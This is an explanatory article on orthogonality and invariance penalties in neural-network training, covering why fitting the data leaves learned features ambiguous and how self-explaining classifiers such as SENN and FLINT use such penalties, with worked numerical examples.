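# Orthogonality and invariance penalties for interpretable learned features

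## Learned features and why fitting the data does not settle them

Orthogonality and invariance penalties are terms that researchers add to a neural network's training loss to make what the network learns easier to interpret. An orthogonality penalty pushes the network's internal features, or their effects, apart from one another. An invariance penalty reduces how much a feature changes when the input changes in a chosen way, such as when an image is rotated or a recording is shifted in time. Both penalties address the same problem, which is that a network trained only to fit data can spread one concept over many features, or mix several concepts in one, and still fit the data as well as a network with one feature per concept.

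Good performance is therefore weak evidence of what the features mean. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish generation, which is judged by how closely a model's outputs match the distribution of the data, from understanding, which is judged by whether its internal variables are the ones that produced the data. Generation has advanced quickly without much progress on understanding, which suggests to them that generation is easier.

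### The basic terms

A *feature* is a number that a model computes from its input and uses as a unit of description. In an image classifier, one feature might be large when the picture contains a wheel and close to zero otherwise. The word also refers to the direction that represents this number in activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of the units in one layer. When the feature is larger, the layer's activations lie further along that direction.

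A *dictionary* is a set of learned building blocks whose weighted sums approximate the data, and an *atom* is one block. A dictionary for piano recordings might hold one atom per key, the frequency spectrum of that key's note. A chord is then a weighted sum of three or four atoms. The weights are the features, and they give the loudness of each note. Some data need few atoms. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Weighted sums of about 20 well-chosen atoms come close to every image.

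A *latent variable* is one of the internal coordinates from which a generative model produces its output. In a model that draws faces, increasing one latent variable might darken the hair. *Factors of variation* are the underlying quantities that generate the differences between data points, such as the colour, shape and size of an object in a picture. A model's latent variables need not match the factors of variation in its data. A representation is *disentangled* when they do match, so that each factor has its own coordinate or block of coordinates.

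Factors of variation are hard to identify from raw pixels. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), an early review of the field, described an image as the joint product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials. The brightness of any one pixel depends on all three factors, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object.

A *penalty*, or regulariser, is a term in the training loss that favours solutions with a wanted property. The loss then has the form

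L = L_fit + λP,

where L_fit measures how badly the model fits the data, P measures how far the solution is from having the property, and the positive number λ sets how much the property counts. For an orthogonality penalty the property is that certain inner products are zero. It matters which ones: the vectors can be directions in activation space, lists of activations over a dataset, functions of the input, or effects on the output, and orthogonality of one kind does not imply orthogonality of another. For an invariance penalty the property is that a feature keeps its value when the input undergoes a given transformation.

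### Different features, identical data

Even the simplest model with latent variables shows why a good fit does not determine the features. In this model, each data point is x = Az, where z is a vector of latent variables and each column of the matrix A is the direction for one of them. The latent variables are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Adding noise gives factor analysis, a standard statistical method.

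Now take any rotation matrix R, for which RᵀR = I. Replace z by z′ = Rz and A by A′ = ARᵀ. Then

A′z′ = ARᵀRz = Az = x,

so every data point stays exactly where it was. The new variables also satisfy every assumption of the model. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, a rotation preserves distances, and so z′ is again standard Gaussian. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, put it, the distribution of the data is the same while the values of the features are quite different. More data cannot help, because the two versions agree on the whole distribution and not just on the sample at hand.

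A case in two dimensions makes this concrete. Suppose that each recording of a flute and a cello comes down to two measurements, the level in a high frequency band and the level in a low one, both as deviations from their averages. The flute sounds only in the high band and the cello only in the low band. The natural features are z₁, the level of the flute, and z₂, the level of the cello, and their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

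z′₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z′₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The table below follows one recording, in which the flute is two units above its average and the cello is at its average.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first feature | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Direction of the second feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Features of this recording | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Weighted sum of the directions | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
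| Sum of the features' absolute values | 2 | 2.83 |

Both versions rebuild the recording perfectly. The turned features are also meaningful, since a sound engineer would call z′₁ the balance between the instruments and z′₂ the overall volume. But each responds to both instruments, so neither detects the flute alone. Like the originals, the turned features are uncorrelated and their directions are at right angles, so checking for either kind of orthogonality would not reveal which pair is which.

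Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and two measurements have two variances and one covariance. These three numbers constrain the four entries of the matrix A, leaving one unknown, the angle of rotation. Stretching an axis is not part of the ambiguity here. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) traces this to the fixed distribution of z, since a standard Gaussian remains standard when rotated but not when stretched.

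### What can break the tie

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a matrix U with orthogonal unit-length columns that minimises the average of ‖x − UUᵀx‖², the squared error after projecting each data point x onto the span of the columns. Rotating the columns among themselves replaces U with UQ, where Q is a rotation matrix. This does not change the error, because (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. The error therefore depends only on the subspace that the columns span.

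The usual way to get individual axes out of PCA is to order them by variance. The first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, and the second is the direction of most remaining variance. This works if the variances differ. Suppose the flute's level has a standard deviation of 2 and the cello's has a standard deviation of 1. The variance is then 4 along the flute's axis, 1 along the cello's and 2.5 along either diagonal, so the ordering picks out the flute and then the cello. If both standard deviations are 1, the variance is 1 in every direction and the ordering cannot pick out either instrument. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) compares the first case to an ellipse, whose long axis is easy to see, and the second to a circle. PCA's axes are also always at right angles, so if the flute sounded a little in the low band too, they could not match both instruments, however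 different the variances were.

The ambiguity is worse in autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. In a linear autoencoder, one matrix encodes the data and another decodes it. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) note that any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the two without changing the loss, so the learned features can be stretched and sheared as well as rotated. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved that a penalty on the squared size of the weights reduces this freedom to rotations and reflections. Bao and colleagues then penalized each latent variable with a different strength and proved that the best solution is the ordered principal axes, up to sign.

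However, the word "eventually" in their title refers to slow convergence. Gradient descent found the right subspace quickly but took very long to rotate the axes into place, and even longer with more latent variables. The training loss gave almost no sign that the axes were still misaligned. A penalty can have the right optimum but a gradient too weak for ordinary training to reach it.

Sparsity gives a different way to choose between features that fit the data equally well. Suppose that each instrument is silent in most recordings, and let zero now stand for silence. In the recording from the table, only the flute plays. The original features are (2, 0), while the turned features are (1.41, 1.41), so both are active. The sum of absolute values is 2 for the original features and 2.83 for the turned ones, so a penalty on that sum favors the original features. Buchanan and colleagues use this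 contrast to explain that PCA cannot learn a dictionary for sparse data because its loss stays the same under a rotation that would in general destroy the sparsity.

Sparse features are one case of a more general rule that the ambiguity comes from Gaussian factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so balance and volume look more Gaussian than flute and cello, and searching for the least Gaussian directions recovers the instruments. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a self-contained proof that ICA recovers the factors up to their order, sign, scale and offset when the mixing matrix is invertible and there is no noise. Moran and Aragam point out that two Gaussian factors are enough to bring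 the ambiguity back.

None of this carries over directly to deep networks, which are not linear. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when x is a general nonlinear function of the factors and the samples are independent, with no order in time, the factors cannot be recovered even if they are non-Gaussian. The theorem that disentanglement is impossible without labels or further assumptions relies on the same kind of freedom in choosing the factors. Extra information, such as the order of the samples in a time series, can make the factors recoverable.

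A similar ambiguity appears in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as sums of a few atoms from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that just 30% of the features in one dictionary recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that fail to recur still span much the same subspace from run to run, as would be expected if training settled the subspace but left the axes within it to chance. Good reconstruction does not show that the features have settled either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used only 5 million tokens to come close to the reconstruction quality of a dictionary trained on 500 million, but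 at that point only 2% of the features strictly matched.

### Rotating an input and rotating a representation

The word "rotation" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. The first is rotating the input. If someone tilts a photograph of a cup by 45 degrees, the pixels change and the network computes its features again from the new picture. A feature for "cup" should keep its value, and an invariance penalty can encourage this. The second is rotating the coordinate axes of the representation, as in the flute and cello example. This changes the numbers that describe the photograph but not the photograph itself.

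Tilting a photograph is different from rotating the axes of its representation. Moran and Aragam mention a disentangled representation in which one latent variable stands for the rotation of the image. If a second variable stands for the size of the cup, tilting the photograph changes the first variable and leaves the second alone. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces both variables with mixtures of tilt and size for every photograph at once, and no camera movement corresponds to that change.

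An invariance penalty can make features insensitive to rotation of the photograph without preventing rotation of the features into mixtures of one another. Suppose that one feature records the colour of the cup and another records its size, and that neither changes when the photograph is tilted. Their sum and difference do not change either, so the penalty is the same for the clean pair and the mixed pair. The penalty does help to separate features that should be invariant to tilt from those that should not. If one feature records size and another records tilt, any mixture of the two changes when the photograph turns, so requiring the size feature to be invariant removes the tilt from it.

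Bengio and colleagues also distinguished invariant features, which discard the information they ignore, from disentangled representations, which keep all the information and represent each factor separately. They preferred disentanglement because it is often hard to know in advance which variations will matter. A cup's tilt is irrelevant to a program that counts cups, but a robot needs it to pick one up. Whoever writes an invariance penalty has to decide before training starts which variations to ignore.

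Orthogonality penalties are meant to keep features from duplicating each other, so that a person can read each one separately. Features for balance and volume would meet this aim as well as features for flute and cello, so avoiding duplication does not by itself give each concept its own feature. Invariance penalties are meant to keep a feature from changing for reasons irrelevant to its concept, so that a "cup" feature rises or falls in response to cups and not to the camera angle.

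## Attribute functions in classifiers built to explain themselves

Some image classifiers score each class by adding up contributions from a few learned concepts. A model might label a picture "truck" because a wheel detector adds 2 points to the truck score and a grass detector subtracts 1. A person can read the decision as a short list if each detector responds to one recognisable thing. Each detector is an *attribute function*, a learned function that maps an input to a non-negative number, interpreted as how strongly one concept is present. Nobody labels the concepts in advance, so training has to find them, and the loss has to favour concepts that people can recognise.

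### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which is easy to read because each input has one coefficient and the contributions simply add up. They generalised it in two steps. First they let the coefficients depend on the input, with a neural network computing them. Then they replaced the raw inputs with learned concepts, since a single pixel means little to a person. The resulting model, a self-explaining neural network (SENN), has the form

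f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ,

where h(x)ᵢ is the strength of concept i in the input x and θ(x)ᵢ is its coefficient for that input.

This form guarantees little by itself. If every concept had the constant value 1, the network for θ could do all the classifying and the concepts would explain nothing. Even with real concepts, a coefficient that changes from input to input can mislead. For example, a single concept h(x) = x with the coefficient θ(x) = x gives f(x) = x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, but the output grows at a rate of 6 because the coefficient rises along with the concept.

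Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a gradient penalty to the loss:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖,

where J_h(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The first term is the output's actual response to a small change in the input. The second is the response it would have if the coefficients stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference is h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), the part of the response that comes from changes in the coefficients. In the example the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. If θ were fixed at 3, then f(x) would be 3x, the slope would be 3 and the penalty would be zero.

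This resembles an invariance penalty, but it applies to the coefficients, not the concepts. It keeps the coefficients steady as long as the concepts are steady. It does not prevent a concept's value from changing when a photograph is tilted.

For the concepts themselves, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three criteria:

- **Fidelity:** the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input. To get this, they trained h as the encoder of an autoencoder and penalised the reconstruction error.
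- **Diversity:** a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to represent an input. They used a sparsity penalty for this.
- **Grounding:** people should be able to see immediately what a concept means. They illustrated each concept with the training examples that activate it most.

Sparsity is a rough substitute for the second criterion. It limits how many concepts are active at once, but no term in the loss compares one concept with another.

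The gradient penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the network scored 98.7% with the strongest penalty and 99.11% without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a SENN scored 78.56%. Its concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. It mistook one deer for a ship and, judging by its explanation, the blue background had counted against "deer".

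### How FLINT works

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, assigned prediction and explanation to two different networks. Their system, FLINT, trains an ordinary classifier f, the predictor, together with a smaller network g, the interpreter. The interpreter takes the outputs of one or two late hidden layers of f, and a shallow network converts them into J attribute functions φ₁, …, φ_J. For CIFAR-10, J was 36. A linear layer then weights the attributes, and a softmax turns the resulting class scores into probabilities:

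g(x) = softmax(WᵀΦ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the list of attribute values and W holds one weight for each pair of attribute and class. These weights are the same for every input, so FLINT does not need a gradient penalty to keep them stable.

An attribute's contribution to a decision is its activation times its weight for the predicted class. Dividing this by the largest absolute contribution gives a *relevance score* between −1 and 1. Suppose three attributes have activations of 4, 0 and 1 for an image, and weights of 0.5, 2 and −1 for the predicted class, "truck". Their contributions are 2, 0 and −1, so their relevance scores are 1, 0 and −0.5. The second attribute has the largest weight but played no part in the decision, because its concept is absent from the image. Averaging the scores over all images that the model assigns to a class shows which attributes matter for that class in general.

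The full loss adds three terms to the usual classification loss. One, output fidelity, is a cross-entropy that pulls the interpreter's predictions towards the predictor's. Another, input fidelity, is the squared error of a decoder that rebuilds the image from the attributes alone. When Parekh and colleagues left out the input fidelity term, explanations stayed concise but became harder to understand, because for most attributes the images that activated them most no longer shared a consistent pattern.

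The remaining term is for conciseness and diversity. Conciseness means that few attributes are active on any one input, and diversity means that many attributes are in use across the dataset. Both rely on an entropy. For a list of activations v,

E(v) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ).

E(v) is low when one activation is much larger than the rest and high when all are similar. FLINT minimises the entropy for each input and maximises the entropy of the average activations Φ̄ over a batch of inputs:

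L_cd = Σₓ E(Φ(x)) − E(Φ̄) + η Σₓ ‖Φ(x)‖₁.

The last part is the sum of the activations, with its own weight η. It is included because the entropies do not limit the size of the activations. For example, raising the activations from (4, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0) lowers the entropy from 0.18 to 0.006, although the same single concept is present.

### The entropy terms on two images

Suppose a model has three attributes, image A shows a wheel, and image B shows a dog's face. The table gives the entropy terms for four ways the attributes might respond, using natural logarithms and omitting the η term. Lower totals are better.

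| | Activations on A | Activations on B | E for A | E for B | E of average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute per concept, third unused | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.53 |
| Third attribute copies the first | (4, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.10 | −0.18 |
| First and third share the activation | (2, 0, 2) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| First attribute responds to everything | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

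The second row shows that the loss penalises an exact duplicate. The copy improves diversity by raising the entropy of the average from 0.89 to 1.10, but it raises the entropy for image A by more, from 0.18 to 0.74. It also raises the sum of the activations from 8 to 12, which increases the η term. Dividing the activation between the two copies, as in the third row, avoids the increase in the η term but makes the entropy terms even worse. The diversity term matters most in the last row, where every explanation is short but a single attribute responds to both images.

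However, the loss does not distinguish duplicates from different concepts that appear together. If the third attribute detected headlights, and image A showed a headlight next to the wheel, the activations would again be (4, 0, 4) and the total −0.18. Training on many pictures of cars therefore pushes the model to merge wheels and headlights, or to drop one of them, even though a person would want both.

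These terms are indirectly connected to orthogonality. Since activations are never negative, two attributes' activations over a dataset are orthogonal only if the attributes are never active on the same input. In the first row, the wheel attribute has activations (4, 0) over the two images and the dog attribute has (0, 4), so their inner product is zero. In the second row, the wheel attribute and its copy both have (4, 0), so their inner product is 16. But FLINT has no explicit orthogonality penalty, because no term in its loss takes the inner product of two attributes' directions, activations or effects. It has no invariance penalty either.

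Attributes that never overlap can still explain nothing. If one attribute responded to every truck and nothing else, another to every dog, and so on, no two would be active together, but the explanation for "truck" would just be "truck". Parekh and colleagues included the diversity term partly to prevent this. With 36 attributes and ten classes, one attribute per class would leave 26 unused, which lowers the entropy of the average. The problem still arose when the interpreter took its input from the predictor's last convolutional block, or when output fidelity was weighted too heavily. They avoided it by using earlier layers and reducing that weight.

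### What FLINT achieved

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT on MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and ten classes from QuickDraw (hand-drawn sketches). Fidelity in the table is the percentage of images on which an interpreter and the predictor choose the same class. LIME and VIBI explain a classifier without access to its hidden layers.

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
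|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: predictor's network without FLINT | 98.9 | 90.4 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy: SENN | 98.4 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Accuracy: FLINT predictor | 98.9 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Accuracy: FLINT interpreter | 98.3 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Fidelity: LIME | 95.6 | 67.3 | 31.5 | 76.3 |
| Fidelity: VIBI | 96.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 | 78.6 |
| Fidelity: FLINT interpreter | 98.7 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

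Training with the interpreter barely reduced the predictor's accuracy. The accuracy gap of nearly seven points between FLINT and the SENN on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the two used different network architectures. The fidelity comparison also gives FLINT an advantage, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge, because its interpreter has access to the predictor's hidden layers. FLINT took 1,548 seconds to train on CIFAR-10, while the SENN took 10,210 because its loss contains a gradient with respect to the input.

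FLINT's explanations were also shorter than the SENN's. In one CIFAR-10 run, an average of 2.6 of FLINT's 36 attributes had a relevance score above 0.2. With a low enough threshold, most of the SENN's concepts counted as relevant, even though its sparsity penalty was 2.56 times as strong as FLINT's. On QuickDraw, adding the entropy terms to the sparsity penalty shortened FLINT's explanations by nearly one attribute.

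Parekh and colleagues also tested whether the decisions depended on the concepts by shuffling each image's activations among the attributes. On QuickDraw, this lowered the FLINT interpreter's accuracy by 74.9 percentage points, to about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It lowered the SENN's accuracy by only 0.3 points. The SENN's decisions on the sketches evidently depended almost entirely on its input-dependent coefficients, so its concepts would explain little about how it made them.

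To find out what an attribute detects, Parekh and colleagues took the training images that activated it most, dimmed them, and then optimised the pixels to raise the activation again, which brings out the pattern behind it. One FashionMNIST attribute responded to long sleeves on pullovers, coats and shirts. Other attributes matched object parts less neatly. One QuickDraw attribute responded to similar strokes in a dog's ears and mouth and in a lion's mane, while two others seemed to detect a cat's left and right ears separately.

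They also surveyed 20 people about ten QuickDraw attributes. For each attribute, respondents saw these images with a written description and rated whether it matched. Six descriptions were correct and four were deliberately wrong. For the correct ones, 77.5% of answers agreed, 12.5% disagreed and 10% were "don't know". For the wrong ones, 83.7% disagreed and 8.8% agreed, so respondents were clearly not accepting whatever they read. But the researchers chose the attributes and wrote the descriptions, and most respondents had advanced degrees in technical fields. Recognising a correct description is also easier than working out a concept from the images alone, as a user of the system would have to do.

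### Overlap penalties since FLINT

Members of the same group later added an explicit orthogonality penalty in VisCoIN, introduced in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024). VisCoIN connects the attributes to a pretrained image generator, so a user can increase one attribute and see how the image changes. It replaces FLINT's entropy terms with a plain sparsity penalty and a penalty that pushes the weights of the attribute network's last convolutional layer towards orthogonality, to reduce redundancy between attributes.

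On photographs of 200 bird species, VisCoIN scored 79.4%, against 77.2% for FLINT and 80.6% for the original classifier. Its attributes also had more effect on the decision. When the researchers removed every concept with relevance above 0.1 and regenerated the picture, the probability of the predicted class typically fell by 0.251, against 0.004 for FLINT. But VisCoIN also added the generator and several new reconstruction losses, so these gains cannot be credited to the orthogonality penalty. The penalty also did not guarantee one concept per attribute, since turning up one attribute for faces produced both a squint and more beard.

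One possible reason is that orthogonal weights do not imply orthogonal activations. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) compares the two in a classifier that separates AI-generated images from real ones using eight learned dimensions. Penalising the weights reduced their deviation from orthogonality to 0.00, but the activations still had a deviation of 2.64, on a scale where zero means orthogonal and eight identical dimensions would score about 7.5. That corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the activations of two dimensions. Because the classifier's explanations describe its activations, its training penalises those directly.

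Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) also applied an overlap penalty to text classification in *Gated Concept Adapters*, which attaches small concept-producing modules to several layers of a pretrained language model. The final classification uses only the concepts, whereas FLINT's predictor can ignore its attributes. The loss penalizes redundancy between concepts, which Ranjbar and colleagues treat as a practical aid, not as evidence that the concepts are statistically independent. To check that the model relied on its concepts, they removed those that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. The concepts had comparatively little redundancy, and the predictions were sensitive to their removal. Accuracy was close to an unrestricted model's for detecting toxic comments but lower for classifying fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones.

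A penalty on overlap can also be too strong. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) studies directions for human-labelled concepts in a trained network. In photographs of celebrities, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together, and their directions are very similar. An orthogonality penalty separates them, but as its weight grows without limit, it most likely produces random orthogonal directions that no longer match the concepts.

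The choice of directions also matters. *ConceptBasis* (2026), which studies image search rather than classification, compares two ways to find an attribute's direction. The first averages the images that have the attribute, which mixes in whatever tends to occur alongside it. The second estimates the attribute's own effect while holding the other attributes constant. Orthogonality training with the second kind of direction, instead of the averages, reduced the overlap from 0.124 to 0.057. It also raised the rate of finding the right image in the top five results from 62.0% to 72.8% for searches that combined ten attributes. Orthogonality training on the averages gave no improvement over training without it when both models were evaluated with the second kind of direction.

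Invariance has received less attention in these classifiers. As future work for FLINT, Parekh and colleagues proposed constraints that would make attribute functions invariant under various transformations. VisCoIN's loss has no such term, and the group's other extension of this approach, an audio interpreter, relies on a dictionary of sounds (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*). *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives invariance a central role in a definition of interpretability, but does not use it as a penalty on attributes. Under that definition, a model is interpretable to someone if the way it combines its concepts is unchanged by the transformations that this person can reason about. A model could meet this condition even if the activation of its "wheel" attribute drops when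 the camera tilts.

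## How an orthogonality penalty works

An orthogonality penalty pushes the inner product of two lists of numbers towards zero. The inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The lists can hold the features' directions, their activations over a dataset or the values of learned functions, and the penalty's formula depends on which. For image generators, the lists can also be columns of the Jacobian matrix, each of which describes the effect of one latent variable on the picture.

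### Penalties on directions

Let W be the matrix whose columns w₁, …, wₖ are the directions of k features. The entries on the diagonal of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the directions, and every other entry is the inner product of two different directions. A direction penalty adds up the squares of these off-diagonal entries, counting each pair once:

P = Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², summed over all pairs i < j.

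With two features, the penalty's gradient with respect to w₁ is 2⟨w₁, w₂⟩w₂. Gradient descent therefore subtracts a multiple of w₂ from w₁ and the same multiple of w₁ from w₂. The multiple grows with the overlap between the two vectors.

The directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87) have length one and are 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes them to (0.95, −0.09) and (0.4, 0.87), which are about 70 degrees apart. Both are also about 5% shorter.

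Shortening the directions lowers the penalty without making them any closer to orthogonal. Halving every length divides the penalty by 16, and later layers can compensate with larger weights. One way to prevent this is to penalise ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of WᵀW and those of the identity matrix, as in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018). Its diagonal terms keep each length near one. In *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016), Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues instead divided each inner product by the two lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle.

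If the penalty uses cosines, the strength of the push depends only on the angle β between the two directions. For the squared cosine it is sin 2β, which is largest at 45 degrees and falls to zero both at a right angle and when the directions coincide. The penalty doesn't push exact copies apart, because subtracting part of a vector from an identical vector only shortens it. Random initial weights make exact copies unlikely, but near copies separate slowly at first.

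The squared cosine is also as high for opposite directions as for identical ones. Rodríguez and colleagues argued that opposite directions can be useful, and they replaced the square with a function that is nearly flat beyond 90 degrees. In a small network for handwritten digits, this gave a lower test error than the squared cosine. They wanted to reduce overfitting, but penalizing opposite directions is also a concern for interpretation. Features for "brighter than average" and "darker than average" might well have opposite directions, and a person would have no reason to want them at right angles.

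### Penalties on activations and on functions

Let hᵢ(x) be the value of feature i on input x, in a dataset of n inputs. An activation penalty is

P = Σ cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs i < j, with cᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₓ hᵢ(x)hⱼ(x).

The gradient with respect to h₁(x) is proportional to c₁₂h₂(x). If two features are often active together, training therefore lowers each of them on inputs where the other is active. For example, a wheel feature would become less active on pictures of cars with visible headlights. A direction penalty doesn't depend on the data, because its formula contains only the weights. *Constrained Parameter Inference as a Principle for Learning* (2022) applies the activation version as a direct correction, by subtracting from each activation a weighted sum of the others, with the average products cᵢⱼ as weights.

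Activation penalties can require far more computation than direction penalties. For a 110-layer image classifier trained on batches of 128 pictures, Rodríguez and colleagues counted 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for an activation penalty and 3.4 × 10⁸ for their direction penalty.

Yao, Mueller and Wang (2021), in *Deep Learning for Functional Data Analysis with Adaptive Basis Layers*, penalised overlap between functions. Their inputs are curves X(t), such as a household's electricity use over a day. Each feature multiplies the curve by a learned basis function βᵢ(t) and integrates the product, so a basis function that is large only in the morning gives a measure of morning use. The inner product of two basis functions is also an integral, ⟨βᵢ, βⱼ⟩ = ∫ βᵢ(t)βⱼ(t) dt, and the penalty is the mean absolute cosine:

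P = the mean of |⟨βᵢ, βⱼ⟩| / (‖βᵢ‖‖βⱼ‖) over all pairs i < j.

When there are many basis functions, sampling a few pairs at each step saves time. For two functions of length one with a positive inner product c, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of β₂ − cβ₁ from β₁. This difference is the part of β₂ orthogonal to β₁, so subtracting it makes the functions less similar. If the penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine instead of its square, the strength of the push is the sine of the angle between the functions. At 85 degrees it is still 0.996, compared with 0.17 for the squared cosine, so it tends to bring pairs all the way to a right angle.

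In a simulation with noisy data, the network without a penalty learned two nearly identical basis functions, and its prediction error was 0.598. With the penalty, it recovered both true functions and the error fell to 0.231. The true functions covered separate parts of the interval, so they were orthogonal. A sparsity penalty on the basis functions did slightly better, with an error of 0.207. When the noise was lower, the orthogonality penalty did not help. The error was 0.193 without it and 0.571 or 0.196 with it, depending on its strength.

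The penalty did not ensure one function per concept either. In another simulation, the outcome depended on a single true function, but the penalised network spread it over three basis functions that reproduced it only when combined. Yao and colleagues note that different sets of basis functions can give the same predictions.

### What separation gains and what it costs

Suppose that w₁ and w₂, the two directions 60 degrees apart, represent "dog" and "wolf", and that a feature's reading is the inner product of the activations with its direction. Adding w₁ to the activations to strengthen "dog" also raises the "wolf" reading by ⟨w₁, w₂⟩ = 0.5. If the directions were at right angles, the "wolf" reading would not change. Avoiding such side effects is the main practical argument for direction penalties. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, proved an upper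 bound on how much these side effects distort a model's output, assuming that concepts combine linearly. The bound grows with the sum of the squared inner products between the added direction and all the others.

But 60 degrees may be the correct angle, because dogs and wolves have much in common. With w₁ at 0 degrees and w₂ at 60, an input with an amount a of "dog" and b of "wolf" produces the activations aw₁ + bw₂ = (a + b/2, 0.87b). The table gives the readings from four pairs of directions.

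| Directions used for reading | Angle between them | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60°, the true directions | 60° | a + 0.5b | 0.5a + b |
| 0° and 90° | 90° | a + 0.5b | 0.87b |
| −15° and 75° | 90° | 0.97a + 0.26b | 0.26a + 0.97b |
| −30° and 90° | 120° | 0.87a | 0.87b |

Both orthogonal pairs mix the concepts, and any other orthogonal pair would too. A reading vector unaffected by b must be perpendicular to w₂, and one unaffected by a must be perpendicular to w₁. Because w₁ and w₂ are not at right angles, these two reading vectors aren't either. The last row shows an alternative to the penalty: a model can leave the true directions as they are and read them with a different pair of vectors. This works as long as no concept's direction is a linear combination of the others.

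How much the penalty harms a network therefore depends on whether the network's concepts overlap, and the evidence is mixed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks gave correlated features nearly orthogonal directions where there was room, and placed them side by side where there was not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts. The networks arranged features by how often they were active together, so that when two related words were both present, their overlap strengthened the reading of each. Making those directions orthogonal would remove this benefit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the features of a hand game overlap with one another, as do the features of a coin, but the two groups are orthogonal. A penalty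 on every pair of features would break up this structure, so a penalty only between groups would suit it better.

Overlap matters only for features that are active together. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out, a dictionary can contain closely aligned atoms if no input activates both. A direction penalty treats such a pair the same as one that is always active together, whereas an activation penalty would not penalize it.

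### Orthogonality and statistical independence

Orthogonal features can be statistically dependent, meaning that the value of one gives information about the value of the other, although researchers sometimes describe them as independent. Suppose a model's two inputs are people's height and weight, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the features they define are height and weight, which still have a correlation of 0.8.

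Features can remain correlated even when they share no inputs. In *On the Effects of Irrelevant Variables in Treatment Effect Estimation*, Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork (2024) penalised overlap between several encoders, using the average absolute weight each encoder gives each input variable. These averages are never negative, so their inner product is zero only if the encoders share no inputs. This condition is stricter than ordinary orthogonality, since the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both inputs. The height and weight features meet the stricter condition but are still correlated.

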